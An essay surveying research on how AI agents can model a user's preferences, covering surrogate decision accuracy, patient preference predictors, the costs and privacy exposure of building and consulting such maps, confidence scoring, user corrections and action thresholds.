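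Core values do seem steadier than single choices, but this helps an agent less than it might appear to. Someone who values independence may want CPR after an infection but refuse it in a nursing home, without any change in her values. Some of the steadiness may also come from the questions, because a broad question about what matters in life lets people average over many situations, while an agent has to act in a particular one.

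### When stated values and behaviour disagree

Suppose the traveller says she cares about the climate and prefers trains, but she flew on her last five trips. An agent booking her next trip has to decide whether to follow her stated preference or her past choices.

One reason to trust her behaviour over her statements is that flying costs her money. Park and colleagues' twins were given hours of people's accounts of themselves and still couldn't predict how much money those people would give away. But behaviour also reflects circumstances. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* summarises the argument of the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker that changes in prices and incomes can explain changes in what people buy without any change in taste. She may have flown because the train cost three times as much, or because her employer booked the tickets. People also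 want help to stop some of the things they do, as with those who watch videos at three in the morning.

The case for relying on her stated values is that she can endorse them, argue about them and correct them, and that they are likely to outlast her mood on the day of booking. The danger is that the agent could spend her money and time on what would suit the person she would like to be, rather than what suits her now.

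Bagaïni and colleagues found that different measures of risk preference correlate at only 0.17 on average. Self-descriptions, reported frequencies of risky behaviour and choices correlate with one another at about 0.1 or less. The measures' reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in those correlations, so random error isn't the main reason the measures disagree. They may be measuring different things, in which case an agent couldn't find a single preference by averaging what people say and what they do.

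Another answer is to follow what she would choose if calm and well informed. This would exclude the effects of hunger and the wording of the question, but nobody can observe that choice, and an agent that tries to elicit it may influence it. In nine of the 75 decisions in the CPR study, the agent recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then agreed with the agent. The participants may have thought more carefully, or they may have abandoned their own view because the agent argued fluently. People readily defend choices they never made, so their agreement afterwards is poor evidence that the agent was right.

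Whether the agent should follow her behaviour or her words depends on the decision. Behaviour is a good guide to small, repeated choices such as seats, where she soon notices a bad result. For the train, the agent has more reason to follow her words, or at least to show her the fare, because she has told it what she is trying to do. Either way, the map should store her statement and the five flights as separate entries, because merging them into a mild preference for trains would hide the conflict that the agent needs to ask her about.

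### How well relatives predict treatment choices

Under the law or professional guidance in many places, relatives should make the choice the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. To test how well relatives can do this, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to a patient who can still decide, record which treatments she would want, and have her relative predict her answers independently. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 such studies in 2006, covering 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios. They report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) that relatives and other chosen proxies were correct about 68% of the time.

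That figure, like a twin's score, should be compared with a baseline. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 proxies predicted whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so answering yes for everyone would have been more accurate. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.18 in that scenario and −0.02 in one about joining a clinical trial.

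Shalowitz and colleagues tested a similar rule on a larger scale. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. The rule is a guess about what most people want and uses no information about the particular patient. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the proxies 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than average, since the same proxies were ten percentage points less accurate overall, but knowing the patient still gave the proxies no measurable advantage over the rule.

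This can happen when most people share a preference. If 70% of people would refuse a treatment, predicting refusal for everyone is right 70% of the time. A proxy who gives her own preference, and is no more like the patient than a stranger would be, is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues found a similar pattern outside medicine in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They asked Americans and GPT-5.4 which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves, and the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did.

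Relatives appear to mix in their own wishes when deciding for a patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't fully set aside their own. It attributes some of the errors to differences in how partners view risk, so a relative may know what the patient wants and still judge a risky surgery differently.

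The evidence is mixed on whether talking about treatment wishes in advance helps relatives predict them. The 2006 review found no benefit, and proxies chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the next of kin assigned by law. *I Wish I Knew* notes that such talks mainly make relatives less likely to say that they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. After a talk about general values, a relative may still have to work out what those values imply for a particular treatment, as an agent would.

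### Predicting patients' wishes by machine

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys of many people about hypothetical treatments to predict a patient's wishes from traits such as age and religion. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would fail to respect the patient, because it rests on other people's preferences rather than her own reasons. In reply, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed fine-tuning a language model on material from the patient herself, such as emails, medical records and answers to questions about trade-offs. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to reach the decision, and how strongly she feels about each.

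Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that P4s add nothing worthwhile. If the patient's files contain evidence of her wishes, her family should read it directly, because fine-tuning strips out the date and context. Without such evidence, the model falls back on patterns from the general population and presents them in her voice. Marchegiani proposes software that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word.

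Her warning about the second case is sound, because a family can't tell from a fluent answer whether it rests on any personal evidence. The first half of the argument is weaker. Evidence can be relevant to a decision without stating what the patient would choose, and a relative given 28 of the patient's earlier choices about other treatments would still have to work out what they imply. GPT-4 can do some of that work. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave it 28 choices between two cancer treatments, and it predicted 20 new ones with 70.5% accuracy. With only five earlier choices, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. In a second test by the same team, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, it predicted choices between donor kidneys with 75.5% accuracy from one earlier choice and 80% from five. Both tests used synthetic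 patients, generated from real patients' answers, whose choices follow a fairly simple formula. Real patients may be harder to predict.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) applied conventional machine learning to survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether they would want CPR. The models were up to 70.6% accurate and did better than the participants' own partners. Starke and Jox, who had earlier criticised the proposal for a personalised predictor, helped develop the models.

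The CPR workshops come closest to a trial of a language model as a proxy for real people. Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). But participants judged this after reading its recommendation, and in nine of the 65 they had first chosen the opposite. The agent matched their initial choices in 56 decisions (75%). Predicting the majority's choice in each scenario would have matched 53, although that requires knowing how the group voted. With 15 people, a difference of three decisions is weak evidence that the agent had learned anything personal.

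None of these tests involves a patient who has lost the ability to decide. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can check a prediction with such a patient, and that someone who recovers may no longer want what she wanted before. They suggest also studying people who are close to losing this ability, and comparing predictions from earlier data with what those people say shortly before they lose it.

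Families seem open to tools that predict a patient's preferences, as long as they keep control. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported using a predictor, but participants wanted to decide for themselves how to use it. Funer and Hempeler (2026) would focus more on using AI earlier, to help people write down their wishes while they can still check the wording.

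## What a map costs to build and run

Writing down treatment wishes in advance takes a person's time. A user map does too, but it also costs money for computation and exposes private information about the user and the people around her. Reducing one of these burdens often increases another. For example, a map built from recordings of her screen takes almost none of her time but exposes far more private information than a questionnaire would.

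### The user's time

Park and colleagues' interviews took two hours each, and Peng and colleagues report that the 500-odd questions behind the Columbia twins took 145 minutes on average. If a user values her time at $20 an hour, the interview costs her $40 and the questions $48. Running the interview costs much less. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late 2026, lists a voice model that could conduct one at 5 cents a minute, or $6 for two hours, plus the cost of the text model behind it.

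Maps built from existing material need much less of the user's time. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns emails or screenshots into short statements about the user. In one test, 18 people exported their last 200 emails. In another, five people let the system watch their screens for five days, and it spent the first 24 hours collecting data without making suggestions. Setting up and finishing the second test took each person about an hour.

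Participants judged 76% of the statements from emails and 79% of those from screen recordings to be accurate. These figures can't be compared with a twin's accuracy, because many of the statements were plain facts, such as where someone works, which don't reveal which hotel that person would choose. Some participants also said their emails weren't representative of their lives, and the screen recordings missed whatever participants did on their phones.

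### The price of consulting a map

An agent has to send the map to the model with each decision, and the provider charges for it every time. The Columbia profile has about 128,000 characters, or about 32,000 tokens at four characters per token. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card* for large business customers also lists the newer GPT-6.2 Sol at that price.

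Each reading of the profile therefore costs 6.4 cents, so an agent that reads it for each of 50 decisions a day would cost $96 a month. The table compares this with some alternatives. It excludes the cost of the model's answers, which would add about $4.50 a month on the mid-priced models if each answer is 300 tokens long, and more if the model reasons at length first.

| What the agent sends with each decision | Price per million tokens | Cost per decision | Cost per month |
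|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of raw conversation (117,000 tokens) | $2 | 23.4 cents | $351 |
| Full profile (32,000 tokens) | $2 | 6.4 cents | $96 |
| Summary a tenth as long | $2 | 0.64 cents | $9.60 |
| Full profile, small model | $0.10 | 0.32 cents | $4.80 |
| Summary, small model | $0.10 | 0.03 cents | $0.48 |

The first row uses the typical history in *HorizonBench*. In that benchmark, sending Claude Opus 4.5 the whole history worked better than searching it. The small models are GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which cost the same for prompts of this length.

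Caching can reduce the bill without shortening the profile. The provider temporarily stores the processed text and charges much less to reuse it, 10 cents per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The savings depend on how soon the profile is reused. Anthropic's cheaper cache lasts five minutes and costs 1.25 times the normal price to fill, but fifty decisions spread evenly over 16 waking hours come about 19 minutes apart. The profile would expire before each new decision, so caching would raise the monthly bill from $96 to $120.

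Filling a one-hour cache costs twice the normal price. The bill would fall to about $9 if each reading restarts the hour, as the price list seems to imply, or to about $53 if the hour always starts when the cache is filled. Google charges for storage time instead. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, storing the profile all month and reading it 1,500 times would cost about $15, compared with $36 without the cache. Google plans to double these prices in January 2027.

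The agent could also save up decisions that can wait and make them all in one request each evening. It would then read the profile 30 times a month, for less than $2.

A summary is simpler than either, but the evidence conflicts on whether it loses accuracy. A longer map costs more to read whether or not the extra text is useful, and a shorter source can be better. The average interview in Park and colleagues' study was 6,500 words, or roughly 8,700 tokens, about a quarter of the Columbia profile. Reading it 1,500 times would cost about $52 even on Claude Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much per token as Sonnet.

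The agent's other work soon costs more than a short map. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge 1 cent for a web search, and an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens, which cost half a cent to read at $2 per million. One search and five hotel pages cost 3.5 cents, more than five times the cost of reading the summary.

These prices can change within months. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna fell from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens on 30 July 2026. GPT-6 Luna now costs $0.10. Reading the full profile would have cost $48 a month on GPT-5.6 Luna before the cut, and now costs $4.80 on GPT-6 Luna.

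### The price of collecting evidence

Processing a full day of screen recording is affordable too. Google charges $0.002 a minute for video sent to one of its live models. Eight hours would cost 96 cents, and a month of 22 working days would cost about $21, not counting the cost of writing and revising statements about the user. Hosted models can also process the video faster than it is recorded. In *The Invisible Mentor* (2025), a model that received one frame every five seconds processed a 50-minute recording in about six minutes.

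Labelling emotions has become very cheap. *What About Emotions?* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2025) compared human annotators with language models on 1,112 sentences from app reviews. One person took about seven hours and cost €268.40. GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models, took half an hour and cost €1.15, so the person cost 233 times as much. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost €0.05. Adding the cost of the labelling guidelines, which was €7.17 per person and €1.34 for GPT-4o, reduces the ratio to about 111.

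The cheap labels were less accurate. Measured against the human annotators' majority label, individual annotators had an F1 of 85% and GPT-4o had 67%, though the human figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own label counted towards the majority. The models did particularly badly on some emotions that matter to an agent. Only about a third of the sentences they labelled as angry were angry according to the human labels.

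At GPT-4o's price, labelling 100 messages a day would cost about €3 a month, while a human annotator would cost more than €700. Both would produce only observer labels, so an agent that needs self-reports has to ask its user. If it asked four times a day and each answer took 30 seconds, the user would spend an hour a month answering.

### Running the map on the user's own device

An agent that uses a hosted model sends parts of the map, and often the raw messages behind it, to another company. Some services are cheap because they use this material. Google, for example, can use content from developers on the free tier of its Gemini models to improve its products, but not content from those on the paid tier. Anthropic and OpenAI charge 10% more to process data within a chosen region, but they still receive it.

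Shaikh and colleagues recommend keeping everything on the user's computer or on a server she controls, but their tests didn't show that an ordinary computer can run the system. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model to write the statements and a 72-billion-parameter model to read the screenshots, and ran them on data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the first model alone would need about 35 GB of memory, far more than a phone has.

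Phones can run much smaller models, but slowly. *MobileExplorer* (2026) tested a two-billion-parameter model that operates apps entirely on the phone, and most of the delay came from waiting for the model to choose its next action. *PastForward* (2026) measured a median of 8.34 seconds on a Galaxy S26 Ultra for a model to read the screen and decide what to do. A model that slow would keep falling further behind if it had to process a new screenshot every five seconds, as in *The Invisible Mentor*.

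Simpler tasks take less time. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), small models on an iPhone 15 took 0.7 seconds to describe an image in one sentence, not counting the time to load the model. That is fast enough for continuous recording, but a one-sentence description of a chat window is unlikely to include what her sister wrote.

One way to divide the work is to have a hosted model build the map and the phone apply it. This suits small models, which in *ComPASS* made better use of a written profile than of a history of reactions. However, building the map requires the emails and screenshots themselves, so the provider would receive the most private material.

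The phone could instead build and store the map, and send the hosted model only the entries that a task needs. To book a hotel, it would send the traveller's preference for quiet rooms and leave out her worries about her job. This exposes much less about her and keeps the prompts short, but a small model on the phone would have to infer her preferences and may get more of them wrong. I still think this arrangement is better for most users, because they can correct a wrong entry later but can't undo a disclosure.

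Storing the map on a user's own device wouldn't protect it completely, because a seller might still learn some of its contents through the agent that negotiates for her.

### What recording collects about other people

A user who agrees to have her screen recorded also exposes everyone who writes to her. One participant in the screen test by Shaikh and colleagues was impressed that the system knew who their roommate was, what the two could spend and when they were moving. It had learned much of this from the pair's conversations, about half of which weren't in English, although the roommate hadn't agreed to take part in the test.

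The system filters out private material. Before it stores an observation, a language model answers a few questions about it, such as whom it concerns, who would receive it and whether the user would expect it to be shared. The filter should block a bank password, for example. But the model has to read the password to make that decision, so if the model is hosted, the provider would already have received it.

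In the email test, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as violations of their privacy. Some of these named the participant's friends. Others described the participant's interests based on a phishing email, which shows that a stranger can add false entries to a map by sending a message. In the screen test, the filter let through inferences about sensitive topics because the participant had viewed and discussed those topics with other people.

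Seven in 180 is about 4%, so a map with 1,000 statements might contain around 40 violations. The true number could be higher, because only the users judged the statements, and the friends might have flagged more. The five people in the screen test were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, and one said they would never have installed the system otherwise.

### What an ordinary user can afford

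A map built from conversations the user is already having, and stored as a short summary, costs less than $10 a month to consult with a mid-priced model. A two-hour interview is also affordable, but it takes up an evening. Many people can afford continuous screen recording, but they would have to trust a provider with the recordings or own much better hardware than a phone. Most people still can't run a large private map entirely on their own device.

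A lack of valid evidence limits these maps more than money does. Sending the full Columbia profile with every decision costs $96 a month. Peng and colleagues found 14 demographic answers almost as accurate, and sending only those, at perhaps 200 tokens, would cost 60 cents a month. Interviews helped Park and colleagues' twins predict survey answers but not choices in the economic games.

A developer can halve the computing bill by waiting for the next price cut, but learning what a user felt on a given day, or why she turned down a cheaper hotel, still takes some of the user's time.

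## Confidence scores, questions and corrections by the user

An agent that can take little of its user's time needs a way to find the doubtful entries in its map. It can attach a confidence score to each entry, ask the user about the doubtful ones, or show her the map and let her correct it. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with small groups. In many of these tests, the only check on an entry is whether it sounds right to the user.

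### How a General User Model scores its claims

Shaikh and colleagues' General User Model repeats the same steps for every new piece of evidence. Suppose it monitors the traveller's screen while she plans a trip. When she types or clicks, it takes a screenshot, and a vision model describes in text what the screen showed and what she did. The privacy filter then checks this description.

Next, a language model writes a line of reasoning that connects the observation to the user, then a claim about her. If she opens three train timetables and closes a page of flights, the claim might be that she prefers trains. The model rates its confidence in the claim from 1 to 10, and the system rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. Shaikh and colleagues have the model write out a rating because the probabilities a model assigns to its own output are often overconfident.

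The system then runs a keyword search for older claims on the same subject, and a language model sorts the results into identical, similar and unrelated claims. The model rewrites the related claims in light of the new one and scores them again. A claim whose confidence falls to zero stays in the record, where the user can see it, but searches skip it by default.

The revision step can raise confidence scores too much. In an example from the paper, the map contains the claim that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, scored 6 for confidence. The user then sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, which produces a second claim, also scored 6. The system merges the two into the claim that the user is "regularly distracted" by ice cream recipes and scores it 10. If the two observations were independent, and each alone raised a claim from even odds to 60%, together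 they would justify about 69%. The merged claim is also stronger than either original, which should have lowered its score.

Each claim also has a decay score for how quickly it goes stale. The paper's examples are inconsistent about whether a high score means fast or slow decay, but in its formula it means fast. When an application searches the map, the system multiplies a claim's relevance by e raised to the power of −2 × decay score × age in days. With the lowest possible score, 0.1, a claim keeps about 25% of its relevance after a week and 0.2% after a month. That rate suits a claim about what someone is working on today but is far too fast for a values map. A month-old entry about the traveller's lasting priorities would rank below almost anything recent unless new evidence refreshed it. Applications can switch the decay off, but then claims about short-lived matters, such as an errand,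 don't lose relevance either.

### Whether the scores separate true claims from false ones

In the email test, each of the 18 participants judged 30 claims. Ten came from the full system, ten from a version that revised old claims without searching for the relevant ones, and ten from a version that wrote claims without confidence scores. The table gives the results for the two versions with scores, and for the full system in the five-person screen test. The last column gives the Brier score if every claim had the same confidence, set to the share of claims that participants accepted.

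| Test | Claims judged correct | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, full system | 76% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Emails, without retrieval | 73% | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Screen recordings, full system | 79% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Retrieval clearly matters, because without it the confidence scores were worse than a flat 50% for every claim, which would score 0.25. But in the email test, the full system beat a constant equal to the exact share of correct claims by only about 0.01, well within the margin of error of 0.03. Nobody knows that share in advance, but a constant of 70% or 80% would have done almost as well. On screen recordings, the system's scores were much worse than both the exact-share constant and a flat 50%.

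Shaikh and colleagues nevertheless describe the scores as calibrated, and say that most of the error comes from underconfidence. They are partly right, because the Brier score penalises an underconfident system even if it scores true claims higher than false ones. In the email test, participants accepted every claim with the top score of 10. A developer could try raising the other scores to match how often such claims prove right, which might improve the Brier score considerably. But as published, the scores below 10 do little to help an agent decide which claims to rely on. Shaikh and colleagues prefer underconfidence because it harms trust less, but it would also make an agent ask about things it had already got right.

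Nearly anybody would agree with many of the claims, such as that someone values their privacy or is aware that investments can lose money. Even the version that gave no confidence scores and couldn't look anything up had 74% of its claims accepted. When participants ranked the claims against each other, the full system won 62% of the comparisons, so people could see a difference in quality that their true-or-false verdicts didn't show.

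### A twin that answers only when it is confident

A confidence score is more useful if an agent can use it to decide whether to answer a question itself or leave it to the user. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 88 people who take online surveys for pay. Each person answered 25 questions about their background and 52 about subjects such as crime, healthcare costs and terrorism. GPT-4o then predicted their answers to 43 further questions from the same surveys, on a seven-point scale. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the number it chose. If that was above 75%, the model filled in the answer, and otherwise it left the question to the person. Participants later answered the questions the model had filled in too, and saw its predictions only after giving their own answers.

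The twin answered 51.1% of the questions alone, or about 22 of the 43, and passed the rest to the person. Its answers were off by 0.97 points on average, while the predictions it made in the background for the questions it passed on were off by 1.47 points. The confidence score therefore separated better predictions from worse ones.

The twin's confidence was still far too high, averaging 88.8% on the questions it answered alone. If it had been right that often, 11.2% of its answers would have been wrong, and its average error could have been at most 0.67 points, because no answer can miss by more than six. Its average error was 0.97 points, so at least 16% of its answers were wrong. If its wrong answers missed by two points on average, nearly half of all its answers were wrong.

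Some of the lower error may also come from questions that almost everyone answers the same way, where a model can be confident without having learned anything about this worker. In an earlier dataset, giving everyone the average answer beat the twins. The same comparison here would show whether the 22 answers contained anything personal.

About 61% of participants said the twin's recommendations often matched their choices, but only 5.7% trusted it fully and 25% didn't trust it at all. Some wanted to answer the interesting surveys themselves and leave the dull ones to the twin, a preference unrelated to its accuracy.

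### Too little data, or a user who varies

A single confidence score can't show why an agent is unsure. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that a home assistant should distinguish between having too little data about a user and having plenty of data about a user whose wishes vary. Their paper draws on work in fields such as predicting the paths of pedestrians, but contains no experiment of its own.

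Suppose the traveller took an aisle seat on three of her last five flights, and another user took one on 60 of his last 100. A simple agent would put the chance of an aisle seat at 60% for both. But five flights are compatible with a long-run rate from about 23% to 88%, while 100 flights narrow the range to between 50% and 69%. The agent could learn a lot by asking the traveller whether she prefers the aisle, but the second user would probably answer that it depends.

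An and colleagues think an assistant with too little data should ask the user or wait for more evidence. If the user's preferences really do vary, it should stop looking for a single one and instead alternate between acceptable options, choose whichever is easiest to reverse, or ask only when a lot is at stake. They also want the assistant to record whether a prediction is based on the user's own history or on what other people do. An assistant that has seen someone lower the blinds every sunny afternoon might do it for them, while one relying on data from other households should only suggest it.

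The distinction is useful, but an agent can't make it from the counts alone. The second user may take the aisle on every long flight and the window on every short one. His choices would then look random unless the agent recorded the length of the flight, which predicts them perfectly. An and colleagues accept that people may base decisions on factors the assistant can't observe. An agent should therefore ask a user once what his choice depends on before concluding that he has no fixed preference. If his answer doesn't improve its predictions, further questions probably won't either.

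### What people want to correct

Shaikh and colleagues let users edit, delete and add claims directly. But when a user rejects a suggestion, the system stores the rejection as another observation, and the language model has to infer what it means. If the traveller turns down a hotel, the model may infer that it was too expensive when she had already booked another. A correction to a claim is less ambiguous than a reaction to a suggestion, so it matters whether people are willing and able to make corrections.

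*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) adapted the General User Model to ChatGPT histories and built an interface, the Reflective Layer, that shows users what a model could infer about them. Each inference links to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored the inferences about them and rated about twelve each, 215 in total. The users picked half of these because they stood out, and the system added the ones it classified as most sensitive.

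Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and about 16% as inaccurate. These figures don't estimate the accuracy of everything the system inferred, because of how the study chose the inferences. In one error, the system took a detail from a pasted job advertisement as a fact about the applicant. In another, it treated a single request as a lasting habit. It also recorded that someone was interested in acting when they had only been collecting ideas for a class. In each case the text was genuine, but the system misjudged why it was in the chat. A user can often correct such an error in seconds if she sees the inference beside the text it came from.

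People did not always want the system to keep accurate inferences. Participants rated 166 inferences accurate but saw little use in the system having 23 of them. By a different count, 15 inferences were accurate but uncomfortable, on subjects such as gender identity or unpublished research. Fourteen of the 18 participants found at least one inference uncomfortable, although average comfort was high, at 4.0 out of 5. Participants were least comfortable with inferences they found both intrusive and surprising.

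Users therefore need more than a delete button. Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict who could use accurate ones, and let others expire once a task was over. Expiry would also remove some of the stale entries that memory systems fail to revise. Participants' average comfort rating was 3.75 for the chat service using an inference to improve its answers, 2.58 for advertisers using it, and 2.34 for outside tools using it to take actions for them. About half of the participants found the idea of such tools too abstract to separate from advertising, so the rating for tools may change as people become familiar with agents. One participant wanted to approve an agent's actions at first, before trusting it to act alone.

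### When an explanation changes the user's mind

Showing people the evidence can also lead them to accept a mistake. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted with a friendly bot called Day for about a month. They also completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which measures 19 values on a scale from 1 to 6. A language model then answered the same items for each person based on their conversations and explained every answer.

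Eighteen of the 20 people agreed that a graph of the topics in their chats represented their values accurately. But the model's answers to the questionnaire matched the person's own answers exactly only 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guesses would match exactly about 17% of the time and come within one point 33% to 50% of the time, depending on the person's answer.

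Even close answers may reflect nothing specific to the user. The table shows four of the 19 values. Weighted kappa is a version of kappa that penalizes small errors less than large ones.

| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Freedom to think for oneself | 75% | 0.01 |
| Safety and stability of society | 54% | 0.08 |

The model did well on freedom of thought by the first measure but no better than chance by the second. The questionnaire may be part of the problem, since people's answers to the three items on that value were hardly consistent with each other. For humility, fewer of the model's answers were close, but they gave much more information about individuals.

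One participant had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2, with the explanation that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in his chats. After reading the explanation, he said it was true and that he just didn't think about it. Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. If the agent had stored his agreement as a confirmation, the map's confidence score would have risen for a claim based only on the subject's absence from his chats.

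Users are sometimes right to change their minds, though. Two other participants realised from the explanations that they had misread some of the questions, and said that the model had understood them better. A third laughed at the suggestion that eating a cheap kebab meant he didn't care about wealth. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire answers and five preferred the model's. A user's reaction to an explanation can make the map more or less accurate, and the agent can't easily tell which.

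### Why agreement is weak evidence

People readily accept vague, mostly flattering descriptions of themselves as accurate, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Bertram Forer demonstrated it in 1949 by giving 39 students the same text and telling them it was their individual result from a personality test. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

Claims in a user map can work the same way. The traveller would probably agree that she likes comfort but hates wasting money. The claim would count as correct, but it wouldn't help an agent choose between two hotels. A claim that she will pay up to $40 a night more for a quiet room is much more useful, partly because she could easily show it to be wrong.

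Yun and colleagues' study includes a partial check for this effect. Participants rated unlabelled answers to questions such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. A model produced each answer in one of four ways: imitating the participant based on their chats, imitating them based on their questionnaire, using random values, or imitating their opposite. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings were 77 for the chats, 73 for the questionnaire, 51 for random values and 35 for the opposite. The random-values answers used no information about the participant but still scored about two-thirds as high as the chat-based ones. Some participants gave them middling ratings because they sounded nice or could have fitted anyone. But participants rated the opposite answers well below the rest, so they weren't agreeing automatically.

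Users checked the accuracy of MIT Media Lab's *Mind Mapper* more directly. This smartwatch system transcribes a wearer's conversations and derives rules about their behaviour, for example that they tend to withdraw in a conflict. Twelve people completed a test of 6 to 12 days and rated 86% of the rules as accurate, compared with 76% of those from a simpler language-model method. When the researchers mixed in rules from other participants, people identified their own 81% of the time.

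That is better evidence than agreement alone, because a description that fits everybody would be hard to pick out. Its strength depends on how many other people's rules each participant saw, which isn't in MIT Media Lab's announcement. People may also recognise a rule by its subject. Someone who spent the week arguing with a landlord would recognise a rule about conflict as their own even if it misdescribed their behaviour.

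Unflattering claims are somewhat less exposed to the Barnum effect. In the screen test by Shaikh and colleagues, participants accepted claims that they were unhappy with their job or struggling with bugs in their research. Still, people accepted around three-quarters of the claims made by the simpler systems in both projects, which suggests that such a rate is easy to reach. The best test is a prediction the system makes before the user acts or answers, as in the crowd-work study.

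### Which questions to ask first

Users will answer only a few questions, so the order of the questions matters. One simple method is to start where the model is least confident. The study by Chan and colleagues in effect tested this method on real people, because the twin passed its less confident predictions to the person. If it had passed on a random half of the questions instead, its average error on the rest would have been about 1.22 points, the same as for all its predictions. Choosing by confidence reduced that error by about a fifth, to 0.97 points, with the same number of questions. The study didn't test whether the answers also improved the twin's later predictions.

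An agent that ranks questions by confidence alone can still ask the wrong one first. Suppose it is 55% sure that the traveller wants an aisle seat and 75% sure that she would choose a quiet hotel over a central one. A wrong seat would bother her about as much as losing $10, and four nights in the wrong hotel about as much as losing $120. The expected loss is $4.50 for the seat (45% of $10) and $30 for the hotel (25% of $120). If she can answer both questions reliably, the agent should ask about the hotel first, even though it is surer of that preference. Her answer may also help with later choices, such as whether to book a quiet carriage on the train. Whether to ask at all also depends on how much the interruption would bother her.

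The question should also ask for the information the map lacks. An and colleagues suggest asking about a general preference when the prediction is based mainly on data about other people, for example whether the user usually wants the blinds closed when the sun reaches their desk. If the assistant knows the general preference but not the current circumstances, it should ask about those, such as whether the user is working at the screen. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, waiting is better than asking. An and colleagues would also let users limit or postpone questions.

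People often find it easier to choose between concrete options than to answer abstract questions. The traveller who couldn't name the lowest rating she would accept could still choose between two restaurants given their menus and prices. People can rank the same options differently when they choose between them than when they put a price on each, so an agent that has to choose for her should ask her to choose.

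The agent should also record its prediction of the user's answer and hide it until she has answered. That way the prediction can't influence her, and the agent can use her answers to check its confidence scores. If the scores are accurate, about 40 of 50 predictions made with 80% confidence should match her answers. Fifty answers are enough to distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 60%, but not from one of 75%.

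## How accurate a map must be before an agent acts on it

An agent with accurate confidence scores still has to decide how much confidence it needs before acting, which depends on the consequences of being right or wrong. Being 76% sure is plenty for choosing the traveller's music but far too little for selling her car. The rule for finding the required confidence is simple, but getting its inputs right is harder.

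### The action threshold

Suppose the agent finds a cheap non-refundable hotel room that the traveller would probably want. Let p be the probability that the map is right about her. Compared with not booking, she gains B if the agent books and the map is right, and loses L if the agent books and the map is wrong. Booking brings her pB − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p is greater than the action threshold, L ÷ (L + B). If B is $20 and L is $200, the agent needs to be about 91% sure. If L is only $5, it needs to be just over 20% sure.

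The rule also limits the loss an agent should risk to p ÷ (1 − p) times the gain, where p is the chance that the claim is right. In the email test by Shaikh and colleagues, participants accepted 76% of the claims. If a claim has a 76% chance of being right, the agent should risk losing at most about 3.2 times the gain, or $63 for a gain of $20.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this reasoning to LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. He assigned values to acting and not acting, both when the user wants the service and when she doesn't. B is the value of acting minus the value of not acting when she wants it, and L is the value of not acting minus the value of acting when she doesn't.

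These values change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. If she is in a hurry, failing to help her does more harm, which lowers the threshold. LookOut had default values, but users could enter their own or set the thresholds directly.

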